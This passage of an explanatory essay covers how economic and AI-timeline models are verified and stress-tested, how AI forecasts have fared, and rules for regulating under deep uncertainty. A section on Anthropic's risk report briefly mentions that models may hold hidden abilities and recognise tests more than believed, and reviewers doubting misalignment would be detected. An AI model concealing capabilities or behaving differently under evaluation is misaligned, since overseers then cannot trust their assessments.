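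The result also depends on how easily one task can replace another. With a rise of 175.1%, people produce about 2.75 times as much per hour on the affected tasks, which make up 11% of costs. Multiplying the three numbers is accurate only if the economy can make good use of a much larger quantity of those tasks. With GATE's default value of ρ, the same inputs raise output by about 9%, less than half the increase that multiplying gives.

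Weak links can also make harm worse. In GATE's formula, raising one-tenth of all tasks to ten times their normal level increases total labour input by 13%, but cutting them to a tenth of that level reduces it by 37%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes this point about AI-enabled attacks on the financial system. A growth forecast that includes weak links only as a limit on gains will miss this added harm.

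Both sceptics and optimists use weak links in their models, however, so weak links alone do not explain the gap between them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, reports that their fastest scenario reaches growth of 13% a year by then. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Jones and Tonetti rely on the past record of automation, whereas GATE ties automation to computing power and lets a planner spend a quarter of world output on it.

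*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that experts' growth forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, more than about how fast AI will progress. The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with standard medium-run forecasts of 2.0%. Even if AI came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only around 4%.

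## Testing a model and stating its limits

Published estimates of how much AI will add to output in ten years range from 0.5% to more than 1,000%. A government that has to set policy now cannot wait to see which is closest, but it can test the models. Analysts usually check whether the code implements the equations correctly, whether the model reproduces the past, which inputs most affect the result, and whether the result holds when the model's structure changes.

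### Does the code match the equations?

Verification, as engineers use the term, tests whether a program computes its model correctly. One way to do this is to give the program a problem with a known answer. Growth of 4.1% a year should multiply output by 20.4 in 75 years, and a program that gives 21.7 is treating a yearly rate as a continuous one. Another way is to switch off part of the model. For example, DICE-AI without its AI terms should give the same results as DICE-2023.

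In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) concluded that engineers can do this kind of checking very reliably. They saw the main difficulty as showing that the equations describe the world.

### Does the model reproduce the past?

Analysts often test a model by starting it at a past date and comparing its output with the record. A bad fit shows that something is wrong with the model, as when a growth model produces 20% growth for 2015. A good fit is much less informative, as Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explained in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*.

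A model can match the historical record and still be false. Suppose spending on an AI product was $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion in four successive years. Steady doubling fits these figures exactly. An S-shaped curve that levels off at $100 billion gives $1.0 billion, $2.0 billion, $3.9 billion and $7.5 billion, which is within the error of most spending data. Five years after the fourth year, steady doubling gives $256 billion and the S-curve gives $72 billion.

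Natural systems are also open: things outside the model affect them, and nobody can measure every input. Economies are at least as open. A model could match the data for every year from 2015 to 2025 and fail in 2027 because a government banned exports of AI chips and the model had no variable for such a ban. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that a match with observations only partially confirms a model, and that people can judge models only relative to one another.

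Other modellers disagreed, though partly over terminology. Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. He used the term to mean showing that a model is accurate enough for a stated purpose, which doesn't require the model to be true. A model that predicts a data centre's electricity use a day ahead can pass this test because the operator can compare hundreds of forecasts with meter readings, but nobody can make that comparison for a model of world output in 2100.

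A stricter test is to fit the model to data up to 2022 and then see how well it predicts 2023 to 2026. This catches models that fit the past only because they have many adjustable numbers. But the modeller knows what happened after 2022 and may have chosen equations that fit it. Publishing forecasts before the outcomes are known avoids this problem.

### Which inputs drive the result?

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see which ones change its output most. In long-run models, growth rates usually matter a great deal because errors in them compound. DICE-AI's two futures have growth of 2.1% and 4.1% in 2100. If those rates applied for 75 years, output would reach 4.8 times its starting level at the lower rate and 20.4 times at the higher one. After ten years, the multiples would be only 1.23 and 1.49.

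Past data cannot give a growth rate precise enough to project output accurately over the long run. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an analyst needs 64 years of data to estimate the average to within about half a point. Raising the assumed rate by half a point, from 2.1% to 2.6%, raises projected output after 75 years by 44%.

Many analysts change one input at a time, which can miss dangerous combinations. For example, a hospital AI might misread scans from a new type of scanner, while doctors catch its mistakes unless they are too busy. Patients come to harm only if the scanner is new and the doctors are too busy. An analyst who starts with an old scanner and a quiet ward, then changes one condition at a time, will find no harm. If each condition has a 50% chance and the analyst varies both at once, each condition alone accounts for a third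 of the variance in harm, and their combination accounts for the remaining third.

Changing one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*, pictured all possible input values as a box with the starting values at its centre. The tested points all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the box. With three inputs, the ball fills 52% of the box, but with ten, only 0.25%.

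### Does the result survive a change of structure?

Varying a model's inputs, however thoroughly, doesn't change its equations. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith, 2014) uses the example of fish in a pond to show how badly a slightly wrong equation can mislead. If x is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, the analyst's model gives the next value of x as 4x(1 − x). The true next value is that figure multiplied by 0.98 + 0.08x(1 − x).

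The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. If both start at exactly 0.3, they stay within 0.03 of each other for six steps. By the eleventh step, the model gives 0.17 and the real pond has 0.91. Counting the fish more carefully would not reduce this error, because the starting value was already exact.

Small errors in a model's structure can lead to large errors in its predictions. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from Model-Land*, call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow. They distinguish "weather-like" tasks, in which forecasters make many similar predictions and learn from their mistakes, from "climate-like" tasks, in which a model has to go beyond anything observed. For climate-like tasks, running the same model more often doesn't reveal how wrong it is, so Thompson and Smith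 want experts to say how likely the model is to be inadequate.

The probability that a model is useless for a question can matter more than the model's output. If a model gives a 0.1% yearly chance of a financial crash, but experts think there is a 5% chance that the model is useless here, the yearly chance of a crash could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 5.1%.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors object that an equation known for its chaotic behaviour cannot show how common the hawkmoth effect is, and that the theorems cited in support of the hawkmoth argument concern a different property. A model that gets the path wrong can also still get the long-run average right, and the average is often what a policymaker needs. These are good objections to the claim that small structural errors usually ruin a forecast, but they are a weaker defence of AI models, whose structural errors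 may be large. GATE and DICE-AI differ far more than the two fish equations, and only GATE allows growth above 20% a year.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters who use judgement instead of a simulation have published many predictions about AI, and the dates for some have now passed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. They wrote forecasts, argued in teams and revised their estimates. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

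When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. The scores did not settle the disagreement about extinction, because the more accurate forecasters' views on it did not differ noticeably from those of the less accurate ones.

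The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts and others with what happened. Most of the forecasts of AI's abilities were too slow.

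| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
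| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In the first two rows, Todd forecast faster progress than most of the panel did. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

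These misses are correlated. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says many of his early forecasts lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong guess about whether the faster trend would last could therefore produce many wrong answers, so the record doesn't prove that forecasters will always underestimate AI progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks his own forecast of AI revenue may prove too high.

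Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. If a modeller speeds up the growth of AI's abilities to match observed progress, but keeps the old assumption about how those abilities affect output, the model may predict economic effects that have not occurred.

Evidence on longer periods is scarce. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders. The researchers deliberately chose topics that change slowly, so their questions were easier to forecast than most questions about AI would be.

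### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI could automate AI research and become superhuman in 2027. They based the scenario, which has two endings, on trends, war games and expert feedback. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was possible. Readers would therefore have misread the forecast if they thought it gave even odds of superhuman AI by 2027.

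The AI 2027 scenario was unusually easy to score because it contained many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Revenue, however, outpaced the scenario, which had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

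The group, now called the AI Futures Project, also builds simulations. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The model had relied on the length of the programming tasks AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation, or whether any would. They switched to a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers.

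The group made a much bigger change to its forecasts in November, in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

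They then forecast when AI could replace the best human AI researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Different methods gave different dates.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only runs in which AI's speed-up is now 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in speed-up per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
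| Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

Trying several methods tests the forecast's structure, and the resulting dates fall within about a year and a half of each other. But several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would affect all of those methods. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up on a multiplicative scale, its contribution is between 1.2 and 2.4 times. The low end equals the speed-up that one version of the forecast assumes for May 2026, which would mean no acceleration since then.

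The earliest date deserves the most caution. If a model gives an observation a 4% chance, only 400 of 10,000 runs match it. Keeping only those runs is correct if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But an observation that surprising may also mean that the equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations and could not reach a strong conclusion. Readers can more reasonably treat the revision as evidence that AI research is accelerating than as a reliable date.

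### What a six-week delay is worth

Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

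The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. A rule that makes a company wait before using each new model for AI research would have a larger effect because the wait recurs. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if companies kept it up while AI research was being automated, would postpone AI that can fully automate that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

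These figures measure only dates. Anthropic said it was delaying the run to improve security and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If six weeks of security work stopped a rival from stealing the next model, the estimate would still be 2 to 3 days. It also leaves out any influence on other companies or on legislators. Lifland mentions that the 14-day wait gives companies practice at slowing down, but his estimate doesn't include that benefit either.

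Errors in the model may matter less for the estimated effect of the delay than for the predicted dates. If the model puts the arrival of dangerous AI six months too early both with and without the delay, the estimated effect is still right. But if it understates how much progress depends on new pretraining runs, it will underestimate the effect. Even if the true effect were five times the estimate, it would be only 10 to 15 days, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the delay postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The estimate doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile.

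### What a statement of limits should contain

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) developed sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis to the choices made before anyone runs the model. An auditor looks for hidden assumptions, asks whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and checks that the model answers the right question. The auditor also asks who benefits from the way the problem is framed.

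These checks suggest four things that modellers should publish with a result. For the training delay, the statement could be short.

| Part | For the estimate of 2 to 3 days |
|---|---|
| Model boundary | Includes the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. Excludes safety and security work during the delay, and any influence on rivals or legislators |
| Untested assumptions | Research continues at close to its usual pace while the training run waits |
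| Results that would change the advice | Evidence that progress depends heavily on new pretraining runs, or that six weeks of security work prevents a serious failure |
| Who chose the values | Forecasters who want a pause in AI research, and therefore measure a policy by how much time it buys |

The third part is often missing, although it can be the most useful. For the gas turbines at Southaven, it is a single threshold. Fitting SCR is worthwhile if preventing a tonne of nitrogen oxides is worth more than about $14,000. A regulator who disagrees with the analyst's central estimate can still use that threshold. The last part doesn't imply bad faith. A forecaster who wanted AI sooner might have reported the same 2 to 3 days as a small harm instead of a small benefit.

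### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Modellers have reasons to describe their models flatteringly, so it helps if outsiders check what they write. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the company's case that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The section on misalignment breaks the argument into eight numbered claims and lists considerations outside its scope. It also lists four limitations, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

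This is much of what a good statement of limits needs, and reviewers could use it to find the weak points. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If limited abilities are the main reason the risk is low, it may rise with the next model, which will probably be more capable.

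The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than an ordinary auditor.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February edition of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR had much more access when it reviewed the August edition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the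 company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August edition. A threshold is meant to specify in advance which results would change a company's plans, so an outsider should check any revision made as the models approach it.

Although METR had more access, the public could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

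Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evidence about the risk of losing control of AI should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. An accountant can certify a company's books in private because other accountants agree on the rules, but reviewers of AI risk are still working out theirs. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, since faster rivals could increase the risk. But the redactions also affect people who rely on METR's conclusions. The AI Futures Project named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for its November forecast revision, and readers of that forecast cannot examine most of the evidence behind the assessment.

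## Choosing and revising a plan without agreed probabilities

Regulators often have to decide about an AI system while forecasters disagree and much of the evidence is secret. They can still list their options and work out what each would lead to in several possible futures. But they also need a rule for comparing the options, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices.

### One table, three answers

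Suppose a regulator is deciding whether insurers may let an AI agent settle claims without human approval. It can allow this everywhere at once, allow it in stages, or make insurers wait. In the benign future, the agent works as intended. In the hidden-harm future, it wrongly rejects some claims and nobody notices for a year. In the systemic-failure future, it fails at every insurer at the same time. The payoffs below are invented and cover everyone affected, in millions of euros.

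| Option | Benign | Hidden harm | Systemic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Staged release | 70 | 50 | −30 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To choose by expected value, the regulator multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. If its experts put the benign future at 90%, hidden harm at 8% and systemic failure at 2%, full release is worth 87.6 and staged release 66.4, so the regulator chooses full release.

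Under the maximin rule, the regulator ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose worst payoff is least bad. That option is waiting.

Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it includes missed gains as well as losses. Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Staged release has a regret of 30 in the benign future, because its outcome is worth 70 and that of full release is worth 100. Its regret is zero under hidden harm and 30 under systemic failure. The regulator chooses staged release because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other option.

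| Option | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | **87.6** | −200 | 200 |
| Staged release | 66.4 | −30 | **30** |
| Waiting | 0 | **0** | 100 |

A regulator who followed maximin would wait even if full release yielded a million in the benign future. One who followed minimax regret would choose staged release even if the chance of systemic failure were one in a billion. Maximising expected value avoids both mistakes, but it requires probabilities, and under deep uncertainty the 2% may be a guess that other experts reject.

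### When does the choice change?

The regulator can instead ask at what probability of failure the best option changes. If we leave out hidden harm and call the probability of systemic failure p, full release is worth 100 − 300p and staged release is worth 70 − 100p. Full release is best when p is below 15%, staged release when p is between 15% and 70%, and waiting when p is above 70%.

This can allow officials to agree on a plan even when they disagree about the chance of failure. Two officials who put that chance at 1% and 10% should both support full release, while two who put it at 20% and 60% should both support staged release.

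Whether a disagreement about the probability matters also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the loss from full release were L instead of 200, the break-even probability would be 30/L. At a loss of 5,000, it is 0.6%, so the officials who put the probability at 1% and 10% should both switch to staged release. Their disagreement affects the choice only if the loss is between 300 and 3,000, so in that range it is worth gathering better evidence about the probability.

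Including hidden harm again lowers the probability of systemic failure at which full and staged release break even. If hidden harm has an 8% chance, full release is better only when systemic failure is less than 12.6% likely. If hidden harm has a 30% chance, that threshold falls to 6%. If hidden harm is more than 50% likely, staged release is better however unlikely systemic failure is.

### Robust decision making

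Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, extends the break-even question to simulations with many uncertain inputs. Analysts start with a plan, look for the futures in which it fails, and use what they find to improve it. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* follows most of these steps. The district sells water to 26 local agencies that serve about 19 million people. RAND tested the district's 2015 plan in a study completed in early 2020.

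The first step is to frame the decision, using the four parts of a consequence model that Lempert, Popper and Bankes described. In this study they were:

- **Levers:** the investments in the district's existing plan.
- **Uncertainties:** population and household water use, climate, groundwater, pumping rules in northern California, and whether a contested project to reroute water there, called WaterFix, would go ahead.
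- **Relationships:** the district's own simulation of supply and demand, which RAND extended to cover climate change.
- **Measures:** whether the region could meet demand. The plan failed in any future where shortages above 10,000 acre-feet (about 12 million cubic metres) had at least a 10% chance of occurring in some year before 2035.

The analysts then built an ensemble of 4,848 futures by combining 101 climates, four projections of housing and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two sets of pumping rules, and the presence or absence of WaterFix. The plan failed in 565 of the 2,424 futures with WaterFix, or 23%.

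A manager can do little with a list of 565 failures, so the next step is scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a short description of the futures where the plan fails. Two scores measure how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, and density is the share of futures fitting the description in which the plan fails. In the earlier hospital example, patients were harmed only when the scanner was new and the doctors were too busy. The description "new scanner" has 100% coverage but 50% density. Adding "busy doctors" raises density to 100% and keeps coverage at 100%.

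The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. According to Uncertain Futures, an online guide to these methods, PRIM starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly trims ("peels") the edges, so that failures make up a growing share of the runs left inside. Each cut usually raises density but loses some coverage. The analyst chooses a box that balances the two, loosens any unnecessary limits, removes the runs inside the box and repeats the search on the rest.

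In southern California, the first description covered futures with high growth in housing and water demand. The plan failed in 58% of those futures, and these failures made up roughly 62% of the total. The second description covered futures with moderate growth in which local temperatures rose by more than about 2.5°F and local rainfall fell even slightly, unless the distant rivers that supply the region became much wetter. The plan failed in 65% of these futures, which accounted for more than half of the remaining failures.

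PRIM can give inconsistent results because a slightly different set of runs may produce a different box. *REDS* (2019) tries to fix this by training a machine-learning model on the simulation's results and using it to label many more futures, with little computation, before PRIM starts. This improved the results in tests on an electrical grid simulation and 32 mathematical functions. However, it can only make the search more stable and doesn't correct mistakes in the original simulation.

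The district's study tested only one plan. An earlier study of the Colorado River, by the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states, compared four groups of projects, such as desalination and water conservation, across 23,508 futures. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. When the river's flow declined, the two groups of projects that best protected Lake Mead, a major reservoir, cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A more environmentally focused group cost about $5 billion but left the lake critically low more often.

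The last step is to revise the options and run the simulation again. Analysts may add a hedge that limits the damage in the futures where a plan fails, or an action that makes those futures less likely. In the Colorado study, none of the projects was enough in many of the driest futures, which was a reason to look at new options such as water pricing and markets.

American officials still use these methods. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft environmental assessment, found that under one proposed set of rules, Lake Powell would probably fall below a critical level in any ten-year drought with flows averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. Flows in the worst ten-year drought on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Readers don't need to agree on a climate forecast to see that these rules would be vulnerable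 to a repeat of that drought.

### Mostly proposals for AI

As of late 2026, most work on using robust decision making for AI consists of proposals. In Lempert's 2025 paper, RAND's examples of its own use of the method are water, energy and coastal resilience. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an online essay, argued for applying such methods to AI. Paz calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and wants regulators to treat policies as hypotheses to be tested before adoption.

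*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments that cannot afford to prepare for every AI crisis use robust decision making, favouring capabilities that help in many futures or give low-cost protection in the worst ones. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes rules for public bodies that should work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but has not tested them. Mengesha recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies, also without running an ensemble.

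*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) used simulations to test a policy that reduces an AI's authority when evidence about its behaviour gets worse. The policy gave less authority to an unreliable AI and more to a reliable one, as intended. But the test used synthetic data, and the policy works by updating probabilities, so it is not a way of deciding without them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used generative AI to simulate policies on a scale that would otherwise have been too expensive. How much a regulator can learn from this depends on whether a language model can anticipate effects that people have missed.

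The main obstacle is probably the lack of a trusted simulation. The water district already had one, and 91 historical patterns of wet and dry years to run through it. To simulate the insurance agent, an analyst would need equations for how often different insurers' systems make the same mistake, how quickly someone notices, and how many customers appeal. Because any of these equations could be wrong, she would also have to run each policy through several models.

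### Probabilities hidden in the ensemble

Critics object that an ensemble contains probabilities even when the analysts say it doesn't. Suppose an analyst tests the insurance decision with chances of systemic failure spread evenly between 0% and 20%. With no hidden harm, full release does better than staged release in 75% of the runs. If she spreads the chances between 0% and 60% instead, full release does better in only 25%. Anyone who treats these percentages as the chance that full release is the right choice has accepted her range as a forecast.

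The same problem arises when analysts vary each input independently. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* uses the Colorado River as its example and warns that assumptions about the range and independence of inputs could affect which policies look most robust. For AI, an analyst might vary the number of insurers using an agent separately from the quality of human checks. If insurers cut their checking staff as they adopt the agent, the dangerous combination of widespread use and poor checks is much more common than in her ensemble.

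The southern California study shows how a judgement about likelihood can enter an analysis unnoticed. The analysts included futures with and without the WaterFix project, but they searched for failures first in the half where it went ahead. The plan's 23% failure rate comes from that half. The plan failed far more often in the other half, and California has since withdrawn the project's permit application.

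The best reply is to report the conditions under which a plan fails instead of how often it fails. The Colorado threshold of 11.9 million acre-feet doesn't depend on how many dry futures the analysts ran, as long as they ran enough to find it. Lempert also wants the people affected to take part in the analysis, which lets them object to a range that is too narrow. In one published case study, the choice of futures greatly changed how robust each option looked but had little effect on their ranking, which is reassuring when analysts only need to choose between known options.

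A separate objection to regret is that it depends on the list of options. Suppose the regulator in the insurance example adds a fourth option, which is to make insurers wait and also pay for a large manual claims service. This loses 50 in each of the benign and hidden-harm futures but gains 80 under systemic failure, when the service can take over work from insurers abroad. Its largest regret is 150, so minimax regret rules it out. But staged release now does 110 worse than the best option under systemic failure, while waiting still has a largest regret of 100, so adding an option the regulator rejects makes it switch from staged release to waiting.

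This is a serious flaw in minimax regret as a final rule. It matters less in robust decision making, where analysts mainly use regret to find the futures in which a plan does badly. They can also use a fixed standard, such as losing no more than 50 in any future. Staged release meets this standard whichever other plans are on the list. But someone has to choose the standard, and a limit of 20 would rule out staged release.

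### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before an option becomes unacceptable. Suppose there is no hidden harm, the regulator's best estimate of the chance of systemic failure is 2%, and the regulator wants an expected value of at least 40. Full release meets this target until the chance of failure reaches 20%, and staged release until it reaches 30%, so staged release is more robust. If the regulator wants at least 60, the limits are about 13% for full release and 10% for staged release, so full release is more robust.

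The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap analysis searches outwards from an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, is probably far from the truth. Suppose an insurer expects 10% of its customers to use AI agents to file claims. Plan A works as long as the share is below 25%. Plan B works at every share except between 15% and 20%, where the insurer would be switching between computer systems. Info-gap analysis favours plan A because the estimate can be wrong by 15 percentage points before A fails, but only by 5 before B does. Yet plan B works over 95% of the possible range, and plan A over only 25%.

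Defenders of info-gap analysis reply that the estimate is the best anyone has, so it is useful to know how large an error a plan can tolerate. That is a good reason to use the method when the estimate rests on real evidence, such as a year of claims data. If the estimate is little more than a guess, analysts should search the whole range instead.

### The case for using best guesses

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, argue that these alternatives still rely on probabilities implicitly. Complete class theorems show, roughly, that any sensible decision rule gives the same choices as maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. With no hidden harm, a regulator who chooses staged release over full release acts as if failure were at least 15% likely, and one who waits acts as if it were at least 70% likely. If the regulator believes the chance is about 2%, a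 Bayesian can fairly ask why it is acting as if the chance were much higher.

Expected value also works well over many separate decisions. At the original probabilities, a regulator that faced 100 independent choices like this one would expect a total of 8,760 from always choosing full release and 6,640 from always choosing staged release. About two of the full releases would fail, but the gains from the others would easily cover the losses.

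The argument is weaker when failures are linked. If all 100 products use the same underlying model, there may be a 2% chance of losing 20,000 at once. The expected total is still 8,760, but the regulator might not survive such a loss politically, and customers might not recover from it. A Bayesian can allow for this by giving very large losses more than proportional weight, but someone then has to decide how much extra weight to give them.

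The main reply to the Bayesian is that a regulator may have no single best guess, or may have to act for people whose guesses differ. Averaging those guesses produces a number that people who disagree have no particular reason to accept. Advocates of robust decision making accept that expected value is often the better method when the probabilities are well known. A sensible compromise is to calculate expected value with the best available guesses and report the probability at which the choice would change. If the best guess is 2% and the break-even point is 15%, the true probability could be seven times the guess without changing the decision.

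### Plans that change as evidence arrives

So far, the regulator has chosen once and kept to its choice. In practice it can change course, although this gets harder with time. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and it is hard to change. Xavier discusses a related "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which governments may entrench weak rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to harm if they wait.

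One response is to take reversible steps and learn from each one. Suppose the regulator starts with a staged release and expands it to full release if the evidence looks benign. If the delay lowers the payoff by 5, this plan yields 95 in the benign future. If the early stages always reveal the other two futures in time, it yields 50 under hidden harm and −30 under systemic failure. Its expected value at the original probabilities is 88.9, slightly more than the 87.6 from releasing everywhere at once. Under these assumptions, even someone who trusts the 2% estimate should prefer the staged release.

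But if the stages don't reveal a coming systemic failure, the regulator expands the release and loses 200. Assuming the stages always reveal hidden harm, they must also reveal a coming systemic failure at least 62% of the time for the plan to beat immediate full release. That is hard to achieve, because a failure caused by many insurers using the same agent may not appear while only a few use it.

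An adaptive plan needs signposts, the things people monitor, and triggers, the values at which they act. In the Colorado simulations, a manager checks three signposts each year: the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fall below set values, the manager starts the next project on a list. Setting the triggers so that the manager acted sooner prevented more shortages but cost more.

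*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes that governments should revise AI policy plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The software trigger is easier to use because outsiders can test it. Measuring the share of research that AI has automated depends on company records, and METR's difficulty in measuring the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that outsiders would struggle to tell when that share passed 50%.

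Triggers also have to distinguish real changes from random variation. Suppose the insurance agent makes a serious error in 1 claim in 1,000, and the regulator suspends it if a monthly sample contains more than 2 errors per 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 63% if each sample has 1,000 claims, and about 2% if each has 10,000. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the standards, while triggers that are too lax let harm build up.

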